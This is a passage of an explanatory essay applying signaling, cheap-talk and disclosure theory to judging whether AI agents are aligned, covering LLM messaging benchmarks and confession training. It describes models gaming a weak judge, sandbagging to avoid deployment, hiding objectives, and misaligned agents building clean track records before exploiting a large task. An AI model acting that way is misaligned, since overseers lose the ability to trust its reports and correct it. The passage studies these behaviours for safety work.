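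| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is below 5 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Messages become less informative as the bias grows, as the theory predicts, but they remain more informative than it predicts. When the bias was 4, messages still tracked the truth and receivers still responded to them, even though the only equilibrium was babbling (uninformative messages that receivers ignore). Practice made no clear difference, even in a session of 31 rounds.

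At that bias, 44% of reports of 5 came from senders who had seen a 1, and the true number averaged 3.25 for those reports. A receiver who knew these frequencies would choose 3 and earn about 80 points on average under the experiment's payoff formula, while one who believed the report would choose 5 and earn about 70.

At a bias of 4, receivers earned 65.8 points on average, although they could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Some receivers simply believed what senders told them, which probably explains part of the loss. Ordinary mistakes must explain some of it too, because receivers also fell 8 points short of the prediction at a bias of 0.5, when believing the message was the right policy. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite other studies in which receivers trust biased messages too much and one in which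 they trust them too little because of risk aversion or general distrust.

One explanation for overcommunication is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed adds the bias, a receiver who expects this subtracts it, and a sender who expects the subtraction adds more. With enough steps, this reasoning reaches the equilibrium, but many people stop early. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their subjects to a particular level of reasoning. Senders at the lower levels report higher numbers when the true number is higher, so their messages remain informative.

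*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* gives a similar summary of 25 years of evidence. Citing a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim, it reports that senders reveal less as interests diverge but show little sign of dividing the states into intervals. Instead they add an amount to the true number. A receiver can therefore infer more than the equilibrium permits if she knows roughly how much senders add.

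### What a sender's eyes reveal

A receiver might learn more by observing how a sender arrives at a message. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, recorded senders' eye movements in a similar game, with states from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Senders saw a payoff table with a row for each state. They looked at the true state's row for about five times as long as at each of the others, even when they were about to misreport the state. Just after they decided, their pupils were about 2% wider for each point by which the message differed from the true state.

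Wang and colleagues then tried to recover the true state from the message and the payoff rows the sender had looked at longest, leaving out pupil size. They fitted a formula to two thirds of the rounds and tested it on the rest. At a bias of 1, the formula gave the wrong state 29% of the time, while receivers' actions had not matched the state 59% of the time. At a bias of 2, the figures were 38% and 78%. Acting on the formula's predictions would have raised receivers' average earnings from 87.5 to 101.7 points at the smaller bias and from 80.9 to 98.0 at the larger, out of a possible 110.

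These gains depended partly on the design. The screen did not show senders their bias, so they worked it out from the payoff table, mostly using the row for the true state. In another version, which displayed the bias and kept the same partners together, the predictions recovered 44% and 24% of the possible gain at the two biases, compared with about 60% in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues also point out that senders who knew how a receiver was using their gaze could deliberately look elsewhere.

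In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the game with students in Taiwan and again found overcommunication. The same students played closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three states, which fits the idea that limited reasoning is part of the cause.

### Language models that add their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the agent's position in Crawford and Sobel's model. Each prompt gave the language model a state between 0 and 1, a bias b and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers then fitted a statistical decoder to the messages to estimate the average state behind each one, as an ideally informed principal would. No person or model acted on the messages.

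Their registered plan covered four models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They tested every model at five levels of bias, using the same 200 states at each. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff and some stressed honesty. Including later extensions, the study comprises 39,569 model calls. The pooled figures exclude Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

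Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed by dividing the states into 20 equal bins and calculating the fraction by which a message reduced uncertainty about which bin the state was in. The measure runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
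|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the state plus their bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was 0.52. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state, so if the models had always reported the exact sum, the information would have stayed near 1 at every bias. The decline in the last column must come from messages that didn't follow this pattern or from errors in decoding them.

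Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference compared with telling them to be honest. The experiment shows that the messages were informative, which is weaker than being truthful, so it does not establish that the models were honest in both cases. A report of 0.52 is false if the listener takes it as a statement of the state, however easily she can correct it.

### Whether the models could have been vaguer

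The models might have revealed so much because they could not work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and how many there are, but left them to find the boundaries. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the correct intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

Given this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27–64%, and Kimi-K3 in 20–45%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated one. The reasoning models could therefore produce an equilibrium message, but none of them adopted the equilibrium without the hint.

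The models may have remembered the formula for the boundaries, which is standard and probably appears in their training data. In a further test, the researchers gave each model an interval count that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 often replied with only a label such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint could come from calculating the answer or from reproducing a familiar pattern.

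The models also had no incentive to be vague. The decoder learned how each model's messages related to the states, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a model that revealed everything would lose 0.0144 on average, while one that used the two equilibrium intervals would lose 0.0496. Following the hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the benchmark does not show what the models would do if vagueness reduced their loss, and they propose testing this next.

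### How a decoding error hid the result

The first analysis of the hint condition gave the wrong answer. The registered decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line between those numbers and the states. This worked when the messages were plain numbers, but with the hint, a model might reply "Interval 7" or say that the state lay between 0.51 and 0.74. The decoder read these replies as 7 and 0.51 and placed both on the same scale.

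At a bias of 0.01, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages contained an interval from the exact seven-part equilibrium, but the original analysis reported two intervals and an information score of 0.17. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then decoded each message format separately, using the midpoint of a stated interval and the average state in which a bare label was sent. This gave six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The percentages above come from their separate check of whether each message's text named a correct interval, which needs no fitted decoder.

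The registered method for counting intervals had a second error, which meant it could never return more than two. An alternative decoder used only numerical representations of the text's meaning and could not recover the value of a written number, so it made the models' ordinary messages look almost like babbling. A principal who uses software to summarise an agent's reports could make the same mistake and conclude that an informative agent had told her nothing.

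Three of the five authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and the other two are at the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Minnesota Duluth. The paper contains an AI-use statement in the form that the machine-learning conference ICLR requires, but does not say it was accepted there. Its authors have released the code and all the messages, so others can recompute the figures, but doing so would not show whether the pattern holds with new prompts or in realistic advice.

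### Talk between agents in repeated games

Language models also exchange messages about what they intend to do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In each round, each model chose A or B, and in every game they did better if both chose A than if both chose B. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each model first sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message.

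Messages made play much steadier. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs rose in all four games, as did the share of rounds in which both agents chose A. Two of the four models account for most of the reduction in switching, which fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly less steady.

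The earlier paper by Lorè and Heydari covers only the prisoner's dilemma. Messages also made average cooperation change more smoothly there in most cases. The two papers share authors and a similar design, so the first is not independent confirmation of the second.

Aumann's objection applies to the stag hunt in these experiments, because an agent planning to play B would still gain if its partner played A. Yet messages reduced switching in that game by 39 percentage points. Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their actions, which an agent can do without doing what it announced, so the result does not refute Aumann. The messages may have influenced the agents' choices without revealing any intention they already had.

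When agents play without messages, their choices can also be a poor guide to their preferences. Among the Qwen agents, 91.5% changed their action at every opportunity. They alternated even in a game where action A had the higher payoff whatever the other agent did. A principal who saw only one round might conclude that such an agent preferred whichever action it chose in that round.

### What a principal can infer from over-revelation

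If a principal knows that an agent's bias is 0.12 and that the agent reports the state plus this bias, she can subtract the bias and make no error. Even if she takes the report at face value, her loss is 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in the most informative equilibrium. Taking the report at face value has the same effect as letting the agent choose the action, so her loss is the square of the bias.

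A principal who does not know the agent's bias can still learn a great deal from its report. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the agent has no bias and a 40% chance that its bias is 0.12, and either type reports the state plus its bias. A report of 0.52 means the state is either 0.52 or 0.40, and the principal's best action is the weighted average, 0.472. Her expected loss over all states is about 0.003. If she later discovers the true state, she can subtract it from the report to find the agent's exact bias. Over-revelation can therefore expose an agent's preference as well as its information, provided the principal can check at least one report and the agent keeps adding the same amount.

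Once the agent knows how much she subtracts, it gains by adding more. The models in the benchmark had no chance to learn this, because each message was a separate exchange and they never saw how a listener responded. A developer who trained a model on the results of such exchanges could reward this adjustment. In the hint condition, changing the prompt was enough to make some models report intervals instead of numbers.

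The benchmark covers only modest conflicts of interest. Its largest bias is 0.12, less than half of the 0.25 at which, in theory, reports become uninformative babbling, whereas Cai and Wang tested people beyond that point. The benchmark also stated each model's bias as a number in the prompt. A model that adds 0.12 when told its bias is 0.12 may report differently when its bias comes from training and is unstated. To correct for an agent's exaggeration, a principal therefore needs to measure it in cases where she already knows the true state, and to measure it again whenever the model, the prompt or the agent's stake in her decision changes.

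## Costs, evidence and choices that separate types of agent

A principal who corrects for an agent's exaggeration relies on the agent to keep exaggerating by the same amount. Her inference is more reliable if misaligned agents cannot imitate aligned ones, or would be worse off if they did.

### Signals that cost one type more than another

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive she will be. Education can reveal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it costs productive people less to acquire. If it cost everyone the same, a wage high enough to make productive people acquire it would make less productive people acquire it too.

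In the running example, suppose the principal delegates to any agent that accepts an inspection. Accepting costs an aligned agent 1 and a misaligned agent 6, and her trust is worth 4 to either type. An aligned agent gains 3 by accepting, while a misaligned one would lose 2. Only aligned agents accept, so acceptance raises her probability that the agent is aligned from 0.6 to 1. Her average payoff rises from 0 to 6, as much as she would gain from knowing every agent's type.

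If the principal's trust is worth 8, a misaligned agent gains 2 by accepting. If she trusted everyone who accepted, both types would accept and her posterior would stay at 0.6, too low to delegate. Acceptance still carries some information in an equilibrium where half the misaligned agents accept, which makes her posterior exactly 0.75, and she delegates to three quarters of those who accept. A misaligned agent then expects to gain 0.75 × 8 − 6 = 0 from accepting. The principal gains nothing either, because at 0.75 delegating is worth no more to her than dropping the task.

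The principal can make the signal distinguish the two types again by making the inspection a third more demanding. This raises the cost to 1.33 for aligned agents and 8 for misaligned ones, so misaligned agents no longer profit. Larger stakes require a more demanding inspection, and aligned agents bear a sixth of the cost needed to deter misaligned ones.

That expense can exceed the benefit. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, uses Spence's model to show that a market can produce too much information. If delegating to a misaligned agent yielded −1 instead of −30, the principal would earn 5.6 on average by delegating to everyone and 6 by delegating only to agents that accept the heavier inspection. She would gain 0.4, but the inspection would cost aligned agents 0.8 on average.

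The difference in costs between aligned and misaligned agents can come from the risk of exposure. Suppose an agent agrees beforehand to an inspection after the task, which costs any agent 1 in time and trouble. If the inspection exposes half of all misaligned agents, and exposure costs them 10, their expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so they will refuse if the trust they would gain is worth 4. If it exposes only one in five, their expected cost falls to 3, and both types will accept. Willingness to face an inspection is therefore weak evidence of alignment if the agent expects the inspection to miss what matters. It also doesn't distinguish an aligned agent from a misaligned one that sincerely believes it is aligned, since both expect a cost of only 1.

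### When false reports are costly

Lying may be costly because audits catch some false reports, doctoring records takes work, or the agent dislikes lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose that reporting m in state θ costs the agent k(m − θ)², where k is the weight on lying, and that the agent still wants the action to exceed the state by b.

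The principal expects exaggeration and subtracts it. The agent has to exaggerate anyway, because she would subtract the same amount from a truthful report. To see how far it goes, consider an agent in state θ that raises its report just enough to pass for one in state θ + ε, where ε is small. Moving the action closer to the one it wants is worth 2bε. If reports rise with the state at the rate m′, its report must rise by m′ε, which adds 2k(m − θ)m′ε to the cost of lying. In equilibrium these are equal, so

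(m − θ)m′ = b/k

An agent in state 0 tells the truth, since the principal cannot infer a lower state. As the state rises, the exaggeration, m − θ, grows towards b/k.

With b = 0.2 and k = 2, the exaggeration levels off at 0.1. The principal reads a report of 0.50 as a state of 0.40 and chooses 0.40. If the agent had truthfully reported 0.40, the principal would have chosen 0.30. But reports cannot exceed 1, which limits exaggeration in high states. Agents in states above about 0.85 all report 1, and the principal responds with 0.93, the midpoint of that group. In the equilibria Kartik studies, some agents in high states all send the highest report, however costly lying is.

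| Weight on lying, k | Largest exaggeration below the pool | States the principal cannot tell apart | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | Not defined | Those within each of two intervals | 0.0608 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | Those above 0.55 | 0.0078 |
| 2 | 0.10 | Those above 0.85 | 0.0003 |

Even at k = 0.5, the principal does better by listening to the agent than by delegating with the best cap, which would lose her 0.0293. Kartik likewise finds that, for any conflict of interest, communication can beat full delegation if lying is costly enough. But at k = 2, the agent loses about 0.02 in most states on exaggerations that mislead nobody.

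Kartik notes that lying costs are consistent with the overcommunication seen in experiments. Over most of the range, an agent with k = 1 would report the state plus its bias, as the language models in the cheap-talk benchmark usually did. But their prompts set no penalty for false reports, so the resemblance does not explain their behaviour.

### Penalising falsehood or penalising deception

A listener who discounts what she is told can be misled by a true statement, and won't be misled by a false one if she discounts it by the right amount. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, ask whether a principal should penalise lying or deception. Their sender always wants the listener to form a higher estimate of the state. It incurs a lying cost for departing from the official language, and a deception cost for giving the listener a belief that differs from its own. The official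 language is imperfect, as when a résumé reflects an applicant's credentials better than her ability.

The table applies their formulas to a sender that knows the state exactly. The state and the noise in the official language each have a variance of 1.

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty left after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 50% |
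| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

Higher lying costs reduce exaggeration, but they can also make reports less informative, because the sender follows the official wording even where it is a poor guide to the state. Higher deception costs lead the sender to correct for the wording's defects and to exaggerate more, but by a predictable amount that the listener can subtract. Deception costs are harder to enforce, because a grader can check for lying by comparing a report with a rubric but must know what the listener came to believe to judge deception.

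In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) measure deception against what the listener expects in equilibrium. Suppose in the running example that the agent gains 1 if the principal trusts it, and that deceiving her loses it an amount equal to the shift in her belief. If she believes every agent's statement about its type, a misaligned agent that claims to be aligned shifts her belief that it is aligned from 0 to 1. The agent would lose as much as it gained, so it has no reason to lie, and she can rely on what agents say.

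Raising the cost of deception further can hurt the principal. If it is high enough to rule out deception, an agent, or the developer that builds it, can commit to a reporting policy before the agent's type is settled. Under one policy, aligned agents always say "aligned" and misaligned agents say it half the time. A principal who knows this policy is 75% sure that an agent that says "aligned" is aligned, which is just enough for her to delegate. The policy does not deceive her, but her average payoff is 0, the same as if she had heard nothing.

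### Evidence that agents can withhold but not forge

When evidence can be checked, an agent can choose what evidence to show but cannot invent any. Kartik traces the theory to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose an agent's log records the share of past tasks in which it followed instructions, and this score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The principal grants discretion equal to the score she expects, and the agent wants as much discretion as possible.

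If no agent showed its log, the principal would grant each of them 0.5. Agents with scores above 0.5 would do better by showing theirs. The agents still silent would then have scores between 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.25, so those above 0.25 would also disclose. The same reasoning applies at 0.125 and at every lower level until only an agent with a score of 0 is willing to stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. The principal learns every agent's score without requiring disclosure, because she treats silence as a sign of a low score.

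Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if the agent may have no evidence. Suppose 80% of agents have a log and the rest do not, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A silent agent may have a low score or no log, and the principal cannot tell which. Let s be the discretion she grants it. Agents with logs disclose if their score exceeds s, so the silent group consists of the 20% without logs, whose average score is 0.5, and the agents with logs and scores below s, who average s/2. For her estimate to be right,

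s = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8s × s/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s)

which gives s = 0.31. Agents with lower scores hide among those that have no log, while the latter receive 0.31 instead of the 0.5 they merit on average. If 90% of agents had logs, s would fall to 0.24. Requiring every agent to keep a log would restore unravelling, even if the principal left each agent free to decide whether to show it.

Disclosure costs have a similar effect. If every agent has a log but showing it costs 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.2 nets 0.1 by disclosing. It gets the same by staying silent, because it is then grouped with the agents below it, whose average score is 0.1. Agents with scores below 0.2 therefore stay silent. If the cost reaches 0.5, no agent gains by disclosing.

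Agents can also choose which evidence to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less than others over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer should ask which other comparisons he could have shown her. An agent that reports the best of five independent test scores, each uniform between 0 and 1, will report 0.83 on average, so the principal needs to know how many tests the agent took.

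Logs and test scores record what an agent did, but a misaligned agent can produce a good log by behaving well while it matters. This problem belongs to the study of track records.

### Learning from a choice among options

A principal can also learn an agent's type by screening, which means offering a menu of options and watching which one the agent takes. Screening requires different types to rank the options differently. In Bergemann, Koh and Morris's model, all types rank caps the same way, so offering a choice of caps achieves nothing.

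Inspection can make the two types of agent rank the same options differently. In the earlier case where trust is worth 8, the original inspection fails as a signal. The principal now offers a choice between the full task with inspection and a limited task without it, which is worth 3 to either type. An aligned agent chooses the full task because it gets 7 from it, even with inspection. A misaligned agent would get only 2 from the full task, so it chooses the limited one. If giving a misaligned agent the limited task yields the principal −2, her average payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2, or 5.2. She would get 6 if she knew each agent's type, because she would then give misaligned agents nothing.

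The 3 that a misaligned agent receives is an information rent, a benefit the principal gives an agent to keep it from imitating another type. Finer menus can require more rent. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) study a seller who controls both the menu and what buyers know about their own tastes. The seller's best menu has finitely many items, even when tastes vary continuously, and it groups some buyers together to reduce the rent.

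The principal could get the same result by asking the agent whether it is aligned, provided she had promised the full task with inspection to those who say yes and the limited task to those who say no. Both types would then answer truthfully. This is an instance of the revelation principle. The principal can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any set of rules by asking each agent for its type and committing to a response that makes truthful reporting its best choice. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) describes how the designer does this by collecting the reported types, working out what each type would have done under the original rules and applying the result.

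The principle does not remove the rent needed for honesty. It also requires the principal to keep to the announced menu after she hears the agent's answer. Once an agent has said that it is misaligned, she would be better off by 2 if she withdrew the limited task. A misaligned agent that foresees this will claim to be aligned and accept the inspection, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing, so the screening fails.

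Dube applies the principle to people who describe their wishes to an AI proxy, such as an automated bidder. The user has the private information, and the proxy follows a fixed rule that turns her description into an action. The most she can gain by misdescribing herself is the difference in value to her between the proxy's action when she is honest and the best action she could get it to take. In one example, her best bid is half of what an item is worth to her, but a safeguard limits the proxy to 40% of the value she reports, so she gets the bid she wants by reporting 1.25 times her true value. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that honest users suffered an avoidable loss with every one. A principal who routinely grants 80% of the access an agent requests gives it the same reason to request 1.25 times what it wants.

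### What plays the part of a cost for an AI system

In Spence's theory, students spend money and effort on education. A language model may spend nothing it values when it writes a longer explanation or agrees to an audit, and its developer usually decides whether to inspect it anyway. Retraining or replacement is a loss only for a system whose choices respond to that prospect. When a company offers its model for outside inspection, the company bears the burden, so its willingness is better evidence of what the company believes than of what the model prefers.

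Developers can also use training to penalise false reports, as long as the system that assigns the reward can recognise them. Training makes the kinds of report that earn less reward rarer, whether or not the model cares about reward.

An agent's reward for accuracy can conflict with its other rewards. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The principal scores the report for accuracy once she sees the outcome, but she also uses it to decide whether to approve the action, and the agent values approval. Suppose she gains 10 if the action succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so she wants to approve actions with at least a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic score, reporting r when the true probability is p lowers the agent's expected score by (r − p)². If approval is worth 0.04 on the same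 scale, the agent will overstate its probability by up to 0.2 to obtain it.

If the principal approves reports of 0.75 or more, every agent whose true probability is above 0.55 will qualify. She should set the bar at 0.95. An agent at 0.80 then overstates by 0.15, which loses it 0.0225, and gains approval. An agent at 0.70 would lose 0.0625 by reporting 0.95, so it reports truthfully and she refuses it. The reports are inflated, but she approves exactly the agents she would have approved if she had known their probabilities. This works only if approval is worth no more than 0.0625. Above that, even requiring a claim of certainty would not deter an agent just below 0.75.

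### Training language models to confess

OpenAI's researchers have tried to remove the second reward, so that a report earns credit only for honesty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which the company applied to a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is then instructed to write a "confession" that lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model, a system that assigns scores during training, grades the confession for accuracy and completeness. That grade never changes the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

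OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from its training and tempted it to cheat, break instructions, scheme or make up facts. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. A principal needs to know this share to judge how much the absence of a confession should reassure her.

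In a further experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate until it admitted nearly all its failures.

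Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this result by comparing the chances of reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more. When the model is asked to confess, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead point to the exact line where it cheated. Honesty earns more if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, even if the judge is easy to fool.

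Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, where it might previously have expressed uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since it rarely confessed wrongly even before training.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions in this test appeared to get worse with training. When Barak and colleagues read them, they found that in most of the apparent failures the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. That omission is serious for a principal interested in preferences, because a wrong answer could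 come from inability, and the model's reason for giving it would have been some evidence of its aims.

A principal might instead read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues gave automated monitors the confession, the chain of thought or both. In many cases monitors did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which is not the kind of wrongdoing that confessions cover. Confessions also worked for answers produced without a chain of thought. But because their format is fixed, a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

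### Honest reports and reports that look honest

Training rewards confessions that the reward model judges honest, so it could produce reports that only look honest. Barak and colleagues' comparison shows that confessing earns more reward if the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. With a miscounted sentence, the judge can easily check an admission, so denying the mistake is risky. But a model might tamper with an experiment so subtly that the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time, and would follow and accept a truthful explanation only 90% of the time. Training would then favour denial. The weak-judge experiment does not address this case, because even a judge that counts poorly can check one sentence when the model points to it. Extra reward for admitting serious misconduct could make confessing the better option, but it could also encourage false confessions.

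OpenAI found that nearly all unconfessed failures came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. This suggests that the model rarely hid failures deliberately in those tests. It also suggests that the tests gave the model little reason to lie in its confession, so some of the improvement may reflect more careful checking of its own work. OpenAI calls the confession method a proof of concept, and trained the model with relatively little computation and data.

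A stricter test would start with a model that lies when questioned. Li et al. (2026) ran such a test in *Spilling the Beans*, using models with hidden objectives. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when questioning finds every hidden objective without false alarms and 0 when it finds none. The original model lied and scored 0. After it was fine-tuned to admit its own falsehoods, it scored 0.98, and questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden objective. In a follow-up from spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe the training data as pairs of exchanges in which the model answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. They report that this training also makes the model make more factual errors on similar questions.

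*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on to the model's parameters, which is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model performs its tasks, whereas confession training alters the same parameters that produce the answers.

Models can also confess to aims they do not have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) finds that confession rates for 14 planted quirks vary greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. One control model, which had learned from a benign teacher and had no planted quirk, still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details largely followed the question. If misaligned models confessed to such an aim 80% of the time and aligned models 20% of the time, a confession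 would lower the principal's estimate of the probability that the model is aligned from 0.6 to 0.27. That is strong evidence, though far from proof, and rewarding models for having something to confess would weaken it.

Confession training, like the menu, depends on a promise. OpenAI guarantees that a confession will not reduce the reward for the answer, but it intends to use confessions to monitor its models and diagnose their problems, which could lead it to retrain a model that admits to unwanted aims. A model whose choices do not depend on its future training loses nothing by confessing, but one that wants to preserve its aims has a reason to lie, like the misaligned agent that expects the principal to withdraw the limited task once it has identified itself. Separating the reward for the confession from the reward for the answer does not remove that reason, so the developer would have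 to rely on training having made confession habitual.

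## What a track record shows about motives

A misaligned agent that hopes for more valuable work later has a reason to do its present work honestly, and if it does, its record looks like an aligned agent's. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this problem for someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, and who can judge that person's reliability only by their actions. The person becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information. The theory also describes when the person benefits from exploiting that credibility.

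### Five small tasks and a large one

Suppose the principal faces six decisions in turn. In each, one of two actions is right, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The agent names an action, the principal chooses, and she then finds out whether she chose correctly. She gains the value of the decision if she did and loses the same amount if not. The first five decisions are worth 1 each and the sixth is worth 20. An aligned agent shares the principal's payoffs, while a misaligned agent has the opposite payoffs, as in Sobel's model. The principal's prior that the agent is aligned is again 0.6.

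A misaligned agent that lies in the first task gains 1. The principal then knows it is misaligned and ignores its advice, so it gains nothing more on average. If it tells the truth five times and lies in the sixth task, it loses 5 and gains 20, for a net gain of 15. Misaligned and aligned agents therefore all reach the sixth task with a perfect record. Five correct answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the principal's probability that the agent is aligned stays at 0.6. She still follows its advice on the large sixth task, because her expected gain is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, compared with zero from guessing.

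A principal who thought that misaligned agents lie half the time would conclude something very different from the same record. She would give each correct answer a likelihood ratio of 2 and all five together a ratio of 32, and would be 98% sure that the agent was aligned.

The result depends on how much the last task is worth. If it were worth less than 6, a misaligned agent would do better by lying immediately, and its first answer would reveal its type.

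A clean record can also carry some information when the principal would refuse the last task at her prior. Suppose the sixth task is replaced with the one in the running example, for which her threshold is 0.75, and a misaligned agent gains 20 from getting it. If misaligned agents were always honest beforehand, she would stay at 0.6 and refuse, so they would gain nothing from their honesty. In equilibrium, half of them lie in the first task. An agent that answers truthfully there is aligned with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, which equals her threshold, and she delegates the last task to it 30% of the time. A misaligned agent gets 1 by lying immediately and −5 + 0.3 × 20 = 1 by waiting. The principal learns nothing more from the next four correct answers.

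People seem to be worse at inferring motives from a track record than the theory assumes. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), subjects played a repeated game in which one "key" period counted more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders whose interests opposed the receivers' told the truth until the key period and then lied, and this tactic earned more on average than the others they tried. Most receivers showed no caution in the key period if the sender had not lied before. Ettinger and Jehiel find that a model in which three quarters of subjects reason coarsely fits these choices, while standard equilibrium theory does not.

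An agent can build a record of apparent ignorance as well as one of honesty. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a known adversary who may have secret intelligence. An adversary who has it leaves it unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target then acts more openly on its own information. A principal who watches an agent pass up small advantages could make the same mistake by concluding that the agent did not know how to take them.

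### When honest mistakes give cover

In the six-task example, one lie exposes the agent because an aligned agent, unlike most advisers, is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as insiders and market gurus. They showed that an opportunist can then mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

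Suppose every agent's information is right 90% of the time, and a misaligned agent reverses its report 20% of the time. An aligned agent is then wrong 10% of the time, and a misaligned one 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). A wrong report has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.26, or 0.38, which lowers the principal's probability that the agent is aligned from 0.6 to 0.37. A correct report has a ratio of only 1.22, so it takes five correct reports after a wrong one to raise that probability slightly above 0.6.

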